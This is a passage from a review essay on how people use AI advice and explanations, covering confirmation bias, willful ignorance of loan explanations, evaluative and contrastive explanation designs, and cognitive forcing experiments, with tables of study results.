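| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

It made no measurable difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference to the AI could explain the changed diagnoses. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is that confidence rose a lot after agreement with the AI but barely fell after disagreement. In their view, an unbiased person's confidence would have risen and fallen by about the same amount.

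Bayes' rule doesn't support that expectation when there are three options and people can switch. Suppose someone gives the first diagnosis a 60% probability and the other two 20% each. The adviser is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks either wrong answer equally often. If the adviser agrees, confidence in the first diagnosis should rise to 88%. If the adviser names the second, the person should switch to it and be 54% sure. An unbiased person's confidence in whichever diagnosis they choose therefore rises by 28 points after agreement but falls by only 6 after disagreement.

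In the experiment, people who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24). People who kept their diagnosis despite the AI's disagreement became less confident, but only by 0.36 points. This small drop is better evidence of bias. Someone who is initially 80% sure, with 10% for each of two alternatives, should keep the diagnosis if the AI disagrees but become only 59% sure, a larger change than the rise to 95% if it agrees. However, many people who kept their diagnosis probably thought little of the AI and so had reason to ignore it.

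The study can't show whether anyone's decisions got better or worse, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. It also provides little evidence about how wishes affect judgment, because the symptoms belonged to invented patients. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues note that people might hold more firmly to a diagnosis they hoped for or feared. Someone with chest pain, for example, has a reason to prefer a diagnosis of heartburn, unlike a participant reading a vignette.

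Kovach and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their experiment, which measured beliefs as probabilities and paid people to report them honestly. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces, half of which showed people over 21. Participants gave the probability that each person was over 21, read an AI's advice ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their estimate. The AI gave no reasons for its advice, which was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing the advice and 66% afterwards.

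Participants left their estimate unchanged in 79% of cases, mostly when the advice agreed with them. The table shows what happened when the advice disagreed. The last column applies Bayes' rule to the AI's actual record, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's.

| Estimate before | Advice | Average estimate after | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
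| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

When the AI disagreed with them, people who had been unsure changed their estimates too little, and people who had been almost certain changed them too much. When the AI agreed, many people changed their estimates too little. Someone who thinks a person is 70% likely to be over 21 should rise to about 87% when the AI agrees, but people who started above 62% did not change their estimates on average. Confirmation bias would have produced large changes after agreement and small ones after disagreement.

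A simple rule describes the averages better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule does. If the advice agrees with you, keep your estimate. If it disagrees, move part of the way to 50%:

new estimate = 0.44 × old estimate + 0.56 × 50%

For an old estimate of 2.5%, this gives 29%, close to the observed 32%. People may have taken "More likely Over 21" to mean only that the probability was above 50%, which would be nothing new to anyone who already thought so. The rule does not fit everyone. Kovach and colleagues compared a more flexible form of it with the version of Bayes' rule, and about a third of participants fitted Bayes better.

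People who started with extreme estimates may have revised them so much partly because of how they used the slider. Someone who drags it to 2% may just mean "clearly under 21", and participants who were right only 62% of the time had little basis for near-certainty. Kovach and colleagues also point out that a full Bayesian calculation would require knowing how often the AI gives each answer for faces that look like the one on the screen. Without that information, almost any change from a moderate estimate could be rational. Telling half the participants the AI's accuracy made little difference to how they revised their estimates.

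Agreement raised confidence in the symptom experiment but hardly changed estimates in the face experiment, possibly because the explanations differed. Hearing that the pain began right after a large meal gives the listener a new reason to believe their diagnosis, whereas "More likely Over 21" does not. That would fit Cohen and colleagues' finding that explanations made people surer of their answers to visual puzzles without making the answers better. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, payments and measures of confidence, so the comparison can only suggest a cause.

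### Opinions that people care about

Participants in the face experiment didn't care whether a stranger was 20 or 22. People are more likely to want a particular conclusion to be true when the subject is politics. Because people often regard machines as objective, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) asked in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* whether readers would be less partisan if they thought an AI had written an article.

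Wischnewski and Krämer cite earlier experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on public-sector decisions. The experiments examined selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches one's existing view. People followed matching advice from an algorithm more often, but they favoured a co-worker's matching advice to a similar degree, so the preference was not specific to AI. The comparison does not show whether people preferred matching advice because they wanted it to be right or because they already thought it was.

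Wischnewski and Krämer recruited 477 people and analysed the 394 who had an opinion for or against gender-neutral language, a divisive subject in Germany. Each read a short article that argued for one side, with a byline naming either a human journalist or a news algorithm, although people had written both articles. Readers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was on a scale from 1 to 7.

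In Wischnewski and Krämer's study, readers trusted articles they agreed with more than articles they disagreed with, by about 1.4 points with a human byline and 0.7 with an AI byline. The AI byline narrowed the gap by lowering trust in the articles readers agreed with. The researchers had expected it to raise trust in the articles readers disagreed with, but it had no effect on those.

That may still have been an improvement. Readers with no opinion on the subject trusted the articles about as much as readers who disagreed with them did, so the readers who agreed were the unusual group. The AI byline brought their trust closer to that of neutral readers, though it remained higher. Neutral readers are a useful comparison, but their level of trust wasn't necessarily correct, since the experiment did not measure how much trust the articles deserved.

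Wischnewski and Krämer describe the gap as motivated reasoning, but their experiment varied whether an article agreed with its reader, not what the reader wanted. Someone who supports gender-neutral language probably both hopes and believes that the arguments for it are sound, and either the hope or the belief would make a supportive article seem more accurate. People who saw machines as more objective trusted the AI byline more, but this attitude did not explain why the gap narrowed. The researchers also could not say why readers otherwise preferred the human author.

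The experiment also changed only the author's name, not the arguments. Its results suggest that bank officers may be a little less impressed by welcome advice when it comes from an AI, but it did not test whether an officer with a bonus to earn would read "+8 points" more fairly than a bare "decline".

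## When people choose not to see the explanation

Many systems show an explanation only when the user clicks for it, so a loan officer who might read it in a self-serving way can also choose not to open it.

Suppose the bank now pays him a bonus for each loan the borrower repays, and the explanation would show that the system raised the baker's risk by 3 points because she is a woman. If he reads this and declines her, he knows he has helped treat her unfairly. If he approves her, he may lose his bonus. If he doesn't look, he can follow the recommendation with a clear conscience. This is willful ignorance, which means choosing not to learn a fact so one can act in one's own interest without feeling at fault.

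People can leave an explanation unopened for reasons other than willful ignorance, and the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people seek information if they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. An officer may therefore skip an explanation because he thinks it wouldn't change his decision, or because he believes he already knows how the system works. Others skip it to save effort.

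### Moral wiggle room

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, devised the standard laboratory test. One person chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. Her choice also determines whether a second person receives $1 or $5, but she doesn't know which option is better for him. She can find out for free by clicking a button. If she learns that A gives him $1 and B gives him $5, she has to decide whether to take an extra $1 for herself at a cost of $4 to him.

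Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of people chose without clicking. People were also less generous than those in a comparison group who knew from the start that giving up the dollar would help. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

Later experiments found similar results. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily obtained information about how their choices affected others. People acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they were given it.

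Only some of these people were looking for an excuse. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) compared the usual test with variants in which ignorance could not protect anyone's image. They reported in an early version of the paper that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained in those variants. They found evidence of other causes, including laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of bad news. Experimenters therefore have to compare people who have a motive for not knowing with people who don't in order to detect willful ignorance.

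### Real loans and two kinds of bonus

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, made this comparison with AI explanations. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and considered two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. The $10,000 loans were real, and the lender acted on randomly selected answers.

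Chan assigned participants' pay at random. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary from an online research library, lists the amounts as a fixed $0.50 bonus or a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment. Some participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction, and many could choose whether to see an explanation of it.

Chan's registration of the trial, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), planned for 2,500 people and three kinds of explanation. The first described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk. The second added a SHAP breakdown of the borrower's finances, and the third included race and gender in the breakdown. Before choosing whether to see the explanation, some participants read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some read that it might use demographics, and the rest got no hint. In a control version, the two borrowers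 differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, instead of in race and gender.

Explanations revealing that the AI had penalised borrowers for being non-White or female made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

These participants presumably rejected the AI's recommendation because they thought it unfair. It was still the more profitable option, and they had not found the AI's predictions to be wrong. Altiorem reports that changes in their beliefs about accuracy did not explain the shift. Many of these overrides would count as under-reliance if reliance were measured only by repayment, although a lawmaker who requires explanations might hope for them.

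According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Tying participants' bonus to loan repayment made them more likely to seek the ratings but 8.8 points more likely to skip the explanation. The share who skipped it rose from about 45% to about 54%, according to Altiorem's figures. The increase was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness. It shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial, and almost disappeared when he hid the borrowers' demographics.

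Nearly half of the people on fixed pay also skipped the explanation, so the bonus doesn't account for most of the avoidance. Perhaps they were in a hurry or didn't expect to learn anything. The evidence of willful ignorance is that avoidance was 9 percentage points higher among people who could earn the bonus.

### Why the bonus is good evidence of a motive

Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the pay. If Chan had found only that people who think AI is fair skip explanations more often, we could not tell whether they feared bad news or expected none.

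Pay can change behaviour in ordinary ways too. Someone who earns more when a loan is repaid has a reason to concentrate on information that predicts repayment, and may consider an explanation a waste of time. But this should also apply when the explanation concerns finances or phone numbers, and there the gap faded. General laziness doesn't fit either, because the same people were keener to see the prediction. (The two bonuses differed in size as well as in what they depended on, but this wouldn't explain why race and gender mattered.)

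The experiment also shows why an explanation may do little to restrain self-interest even if it works on the people who read it. Those with the most to gain from following the AI's recommendation were the least likely to look at the reasons against it.

Chan also let participants cut another participant's bonus of up to $10, paying one cent for each dollar they removed. They took 13.3% of earnings from people with the repayment bonus who had accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. Not looking may have eased the decision-makers' consciences, but it did not protect them from blame. Grossman and Hua, however, cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance did protect people from some blame. Because punishing others cost so little in Chan's experiment, the penalties mainly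 measure disapproval.

### Explanations that people undervalue

People may also pass up an explanation because they misjudge how useful it would be. Chan tested this in a second experiment, which removed the conflict between fairness and profit. In his registration, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), he planned for 1,000 people to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label. The bidding rules were set up so that people did best by bidding what the explanation was worth to them.

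After the first bid, participants learned from a private note that the applicant had spent his two-year employment gap on an accredited training programme. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant job loss, so its label might be wrong, but only if the gap had caused that label.

The note should make the explanation more valuable. For example, suppose 60% of applicants with a high-risk label default, and that half the labels result mainly from employment gaps and half from debts. Suppose also that an applicant who was labelled because of a gap, but was in training, has only a 20% chance of default.

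| What the participant has | Best prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Defaulted | 60% |
| Label and explanation | Defaulted | 60% |
| Label and note | Repaid | 60% |
| Label, note and explanation | Repaid if the gap caused the label, defaulted if debts did | 70% |

Without the note, the explanation is worth nothing to the participant, who should predict a default whichever feature it names. Once the participant has the note, the explanation raises the chance of a correct prediction by 10 percentage points, which is worth $1 if a correct prediction earns $10.

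In the experiment, the amount people were willing to pay fell by 25.6% after they read the note, but rose by 23.7% among people who had a short guide that worked through both cases. Chan calls the mistake a failure of contingent reasoning. To value the explanation correctly, people have to imagine each thing they might learn from it and work out how they would respond. Many may have stopped reasoning once they thought the gap was harmless, and concluded that they had nothing left to learn.

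Everyone first bid without the note, so fading curiosity could explain some of the fall. But the guided group bid in the same order, and its bids rose. The guide may also have made people think they were supposed to pay more, in which case the rise overstates how well they understood the logic.

People can make this error without a motive, since nobody in the experiment gained by staying ignorant. It could easily affect the officer who remembers that the bank's own computer failure delayed the baker's payments. The system doesn't have that information, but he can't tell whether it matters until he sees how much the missed payments contributed to the recommendation. If he leaves the explanation closed because he already knows about the payments, he misses a case where it would have helped him. Training him to think through both possibilities might correct this mistake, but it wouldn't help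 an officer who is avoiding bad news.

### Avoiding temptation

People sometimes avoid information that would make them more selfish. In *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* (*Decision Analysis*), Momsen, Bachler and colleagues gave participants, mostly students, a knapsack problem. They had to choose which of ten customer orders to produce on a machine with room for 100 units. Each order had a size, a revenue and a cost for rejecting it, so the best combination was hard to find. A free computer-generated aid could mark a recommended set of orders but gave no reasons, so the experiment concerns advice rather than explanations.

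The first part tested whether people avoid advice that might show they had chosen badly. One group could open the aid from the start, and another only after making a first choice. In the second group, 185 of 218 people (85%) opened it. In the first group, about 73% or 83% did, depending on which of the two decisions one counts. People who had already made a choice were therefore no more likely to avoid the aid.

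This is reassuring, but participants had little pride at stake and a good financial reason to look. In the second group, people who opened the aid earned an average of €4.65, compared with €2.07 for those who didn't. An officer who has defended a decision to his manager might find it harder to ask whether he was wrong.

In the second part, each choice also affected another person, who lost money for every unit by which the chosen orders missed the machine's capacity. There were now two aids. The selfish aid recommended orders that paid the participant €5.60 and the other person €0.40, and the fair aid recommended orders that paid each of them €3.20. Some participants saw both recommendations, and others saw one and could click to see the other.

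| What participants saw | People | Own average payout | Other person's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids | 152 | €3.25 | €1.04 |
| Selfish aid, left the fair one closed | 74 | €2.83 | €1.19 |
| Selfish aid, opened the fair one | 76 | €3.98 | €1.28 |
| Fair aid, left the selfish one closed | 44 | €2.31 | €1.94 |
| Fair aid, opened the selfish one | 75 | €4.19 | €0.99 |

Hiding the fair aid did not significantly increase participants' own earnings compared with showing both aids. Hiding the selfish aid helped the other person, who received about €1.34 on average instead of €1.04, though this difference is only just statistically significant. Momsen and colleagues conclude that people avoided information that could tempt them to act selfishly. They interpret this as a way of committing to a kinder choice, much as someone on a diet might not look at the dessert menu. Grossman and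 Hua describe other experiments in which people avoided information for this reason, but call such behaviour "rare and fragile".

Momsen and colleagues also discuss alternative explanations, and the figures are consistent with some of them. When only the fair recommendation was shown, some people may have copied it without thinking about temptation. More people left the fair aid closed (49%) than the selfish one (37%), so participants did not avoid the selfish aid in particular. Those who left the fair aid closed also earned less than those who opened it, which looks more like inattention than looking for an excuse to take more.

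The result doesn't contradict Chan's, because hiding the fair aid kept little information from participants. The instructions explained how their choice affected the other person, and the selfish aid displayed that person's low score beside the participant's own. In Chan's experiment, people who skipped the explanation could avoid learning that the AI had penalised someone for her race or gender.

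### On request or on the screen

If explanations are available on request, people with a reason not to look will open them least. Showing explanations to everyone may not solve this, since Spillner and colleagues found that many people barely glance at an explanation already in front of them. Beretta and Rinzivillo add that a system that explains every step can overwhelm its users.

The default still matters, particularly for people who want an excuse. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which the share of people who stayed ignorant dropped sharply when they had to actively choose whether to see the information, and dropped further when they would see it unless they declined. When ignorance gave no excuse for selfishness, people readily clicked to find out, even if the default was not to know. People find it easier to say they never thought to look than to explain why they chose not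 to. Time pressure also increases willful ignorance, so an officer with thirty files to clear may be especially likely to leave an awkward explanation unopened.

An optional display may also miss the people whom it would affect most. In *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster used a laboratory experiment and data from university canteens to study the effects of information about intensive farming. People who preferred to avoid the information responded strongly to it, but the change in their behaviour disappeared within two weeks. Showing officers once that a system treats women unfairly would probably not have a lasting effect. Repeating the message on every file might sustain the effect, or might teach officers to ignore it.

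But skipping an explanation is often harmless. Spillner and colleagues found that final answers were right 75% of the time when people spent less than two seconds on the AI's suggestion, compared with 67% when they spent more than twenty. Easy cases probably took less time, so the difference doesn't show that haste improved anyone's judgement. Still, the finding suggests that making people read every explanation in full would waste much of their time.

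A bank could instead always display the short part an officer might prefer not to know, such as "gender: +3 points", and show the rest of the explanation only on request. One line takes little effort to read, and an officer can't easily claim he didn't know where to find it. Chan's experiments did not test this arrangement. Officers could still ignore the line, so the bank might also have the explanations checked by an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

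## Interfaces that argue both sides or ask for a hypothesis first

Even when users can't skip an explanation, it still comes with a recommendation. A loan officer who reads "decline" and a list of reasons has a conclusion to argue for or against, and if he earns a bonus for every loan he signs, he will probably argue against it. Some designers have therefore built interfaces that withhold the recommendation, compare it with the choice the user was likely to make, turn the reasons into questions, or attach a criticism to each suggestion.

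### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares most current systems to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When an audience of more than 100 people had to choose between them, only three chose Bluster. The others may like the idea of Prudence more than the work she makes them do, and Miller expects many users to choose less work and get worse results.

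Miller calls the Prudence design evaluative AI. He wants it to prevent fixation, which means searching for evidence about one hypothesis without considering others. He cites J. W. Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

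In Miller's main example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three likely ones without ranking them. The doctor picks one, basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it. She can then look at the other conditions, compare any two, and decide.

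The loan officer would pick "she will repay" and see the baker's nine years in business and her savings on one side, and her debts and missed payments on the other. With only two possible outcomes, evidence against repayment is evidence for default, so the display contains the same four items as an ordinary feature-based explanation, without the prediction. The design differs more from an ordinary explanation when there are several options to explore.

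Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence = log [P(*x* given *h*)/P(*x* given not *h*)]

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had missed two payments the year before, compared with 10% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, so the missed payments have a weight of log 3 = 1.1 for default and −1.1 for repayment. By themselves, they would raise a 12% risk of default to 29%. Le and colleagues' model added up the weights of all the facts, which assumes they are independent. It would therefore not account for debt and missed payments making each other worse.

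In their experiment, 302 people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was right about six of them. People earned a bonus for getting at least nine right, so they had no reason to hope for one price over another. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's prediction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between how likely people thought an answer was and whether it was right, so lower is better.

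| What people saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence on it | 82% | 74% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices, prediction hidden | 76% | 53% | 0.27 |

When people saw evidence on all three prices, their answers matched the model's wrong predictions 21 percentage points less often than with the usual design, and its right predictions only 7 points less often. They got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones and took no longer. But if people reacted the same way to a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would get fewer answers right than with the usual design, even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction found the right price.

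The AI's prediction sometimes influenced people even when it was hidden. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. In a follow-up study where people explained their choices, everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Participants could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for or against a high income.

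| What people saw | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence on both sides | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, but the evaluative group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%. The gap between it and the group with bare recommendations is about three times the standard error. Choosing the largest of ten possible gaps exaggerates its importance, but the figures still give more reason to suspect harm than benefit.

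The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while only 63% of Kornowicz's evaluative group opened it in every round. Kornowicz's task also had two outcomes instead of three, so there were no further options to explore. Finally, Le and colleagues' display helped mainly when the model was wrong, which was half the time in their experiment, while Kornowicz's model was wrong for only 25% of the people in the pool.

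Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design changes how much evidence people require before they say yes. They asked 290 people in Britain whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They then used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart (*d′*) from their threshold for saying yes (*c*):

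*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes a person reports, and *F* is the share of absent themes they report. Z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0. For example, a loan officer who flags 80% of future defaulters and 20% of good borrowers has a *d′* of 1.7 and a *c* of 0. A colleague who flags 90% and 34% has the same *d′* but a *c* of −0.4, because she needs less evidence to flag someone.

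Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. Compared with having no AI, a bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not a significant change. Decisions took longest with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

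People without AI were already very reluctant to report a theme, with a threshold of about 1.16, and recommendations lowered that threshold towards zero. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but whether it is one depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The difference between the evaluative design and a bare recommendation was only 0.10, which could be chance.

### Answering the choice people were likely to make

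An evaluative system waits for the user to propose an answer, while a contrastive explanation starts from a guess at what the answer will be. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), one model chooses the AI's answer. A second model, trained on choices that people made without help, predicts what a person would choose. The software then compares the two answers on each criterion:

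difference = weight of the criterion × (fit of the AI's answer − fit of the likely human answer)

A language model describes the differences in a short text and leaves out any points on which the two answers are equally good. For the baker, the text might read: "Many officers would approve this loan because the bakery has traded for nine years. The system recommends declining because debt payments already take 45% of her income."

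Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 Americans to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Participants judged five cases alone, then 14 with help from an AI that was right on ten, then five more alone. In one case, a 62-year-old named Natalie wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. The AI predicted that many people would pick resistance training, and explained that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

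| What people saw | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's answer | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People learned more from the comparison with a predicted answer than from ordinary reasons, but it did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because when the AI was wrong, the software compared its answer with an even worse one. But a contrastive explanation is always an argument for the AI's answer, which is why Miller regards it as a form of persuasion.

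The comparison with a predicted answer also helped people more if they scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. They got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. People whose first answer was criticised felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the comparison before they answered.

Participants in this experiment had no reason to want pilates to be the right answer. An officer whose bonus depends on approvals might find a contrastive explanation harder to ignore, since it rebuts the argument he would have used, or he might treat it as one more objection to overcome. A model trained on past decisions by such officers would have an odd advantage, because it would learn to predict their self-serving approvals.

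### Questions and criticisms

The officer's screen could replace the statement that heavy debts raised the baker's risk with a question: "If debt payments already take 45% of her income, how would she pay for the oven in a slow month?" *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. People who saw questions were better at spotting flawed statements than both people who had no help and people who saw ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, the questions also made people more eager to check information against other sources.

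Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing motivated reasoning, because many people want arguments for their own side of a divisive issue to be sound. But an overall improvement could come entirely from statements that people disliked or didn't care about. To show that questions restrain motivated reasoning, researchers would have to find that questions help people see flaws in arguments for their own side. Questions can also mislead people. If the system had misread the baker's debts, asking about them would draw the officer's attention to a problem that didn't exist.

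Provocations are short criticisms attached to an AI's suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested them with 24 people who used an AI to shortlist either charities for a grant or bad films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the list, and half the participants also saw a provocation with each criterion. For example, a criterion that favoured detailed proposals came with a warning that detail does not guarantee success. Similarly, a bank could attach a note to a bakery's "nine years in business" saying that a long record doesn't show the bakery can carry more debt.

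In interviews and in comments made while they worked, participants said the provocations made them think more critically. Their shortlists also varied more from person to person. For charities, the median similarity between two people's lists (where 1 means identical) was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. Neither these differences nor those in questionnaire scores for reflection and trust were statistically significant, but with six people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. More varied lists are also not necessarily better, and the tasks had no correct answer and no outcome that would benefit participants.

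### Unwelcome advice for welcome reasons

People may accept unwelcome advice more readily if the reasons appeal to something they already care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in Britain and the United States complete a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the advice for someone who values caring for others more than achievement.

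| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the decision and the reasons | Go to the party | It shows you care about your friend | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only the reasons | Stay at home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people may want an alternative to their preferred decision, as long as it is based on their own values. If so, a bank's lending software could show a loan officer who cares about local businesses that a baker might lose her bakery if she takes a loan she can't afford. He may take that more seriously than a warning about the bank's losses.

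However, a simpler explanation is that people picked an adviser who agreed with their own decision. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Two advisers recommended this expected decision, and people who preferred it split their choices between them. Anyone who actually preferred the other decision had only one adviser to choose. If the questionnaire predicted people's preferences 60% of the time, this would produce almost exactly the result Park and colleagues found. People also showed no clear preference for matching reasons when choosing between the two advisers who recommended the expected decision. A fourth adviser, who gave the other decision and the other reasons, would have helped to settle the question.

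Participants also had no clear favourite when they considered the advisers for new tasks. They declined help in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act for them.

Even if people really do prefer such an adviser, that does not show that it improves decisions. The study's choices were hypothetical, the dilemmas had no right answers, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The technique would also work for bad advice. A lender that wanted more business could use the same officer's concern for local shops to make a risky loan attractive.

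### Effort, false balance and one-sided searching

One objection to these designs is that they make people work harder. Miller accepts this, but argues that evaluative AI gives people control and follows the way they naturally reason. He recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore, so it would not suit an officer who has to clear thirty files by five o'clock. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) makes a similar case for people who report illegal content online, because they are responsible for the legal judgement. In the tests by Kornowicz and by Benk and Miller, people took longer than they did with a recommendation alone and were no more accurate.

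False balance is a more serious problem, because showing a case for each side can make a weak case look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 loan applicants each have a 2% risk of default, and a loan officer reads equally long arguments for approving and declining each one. If the arguments lead the officer to decline ten of them, on average the bank avoids 0.2 defaults and turns away 9.8 people who would have repaid.

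Miller's design partly addresses this by filtering out unlikely options first, but when there are only two options, filtering one out amounts to recommending the other. Le and colleagues also display the strength of each piece of evidence, so the two sides need not look equal. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such systems on computational argumentation, which formally represents how arguments support and attack one another. This might let software work out that one side's case fails, but showing that result would again amount to a recommendation.

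The available figures suggest that false balance leads people to accept fewer correct answers. Le and colleagues' evaluative display made people match correct predictions less often (76% instead of 82%), and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted fewer correct answers with dual explanations than with reasoning traces. Neither comparison separates cases where one side was plainly right from close cases, although the harm should differ most between these two groups.

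Users may also read only the evidence they like. The officer with a bonus could open the case for approving and leave the case against it closed. Most of Kornowicz's participants opened both cases, usually seconds apart, but they were paid for accuracy. In Chan's lending experiment, people who could profit from following the AI were more likely to skip its explanation.

Miller suggests that when a user selects evidence for a hypothesis, the system should highlight other evidence that strongly counts against it. If the officer selects the nine years in business, the debts appear beside them. Other designs show a counter-explanation only when a user seems to trust the system too much. These designs make the opposing evidence harder to miss, but the officer still decides how much it matters, and Kunda found that a preferred conclusion affects that judgement too.

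None of these experiments varied what people stood to gain from a particular answer, so they don't show whether these designs reduce motivated reasoning. The designs could even make it worse. For example, a display of both sides gives a loan officer who wants to approve a loan arguments he would have to come up with himself if he saw only "decline".

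## Changing the workflow and adapting to the user

A bank can keep the screen's content the same but change when loan officers see it, or it can show different things to different officers. Some of these corrections slow everyone down in the same way, while others use software to work out who needs help and when.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds interface steps that make people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. People had to click to see the AI's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed an image.

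The 199 American participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient, so anyone who studied the photograph had a chance of catching the mistake. Other participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows which ingredient participants chose to remove. The last row follows from the first two, given the AI's 75% accuracy.

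| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
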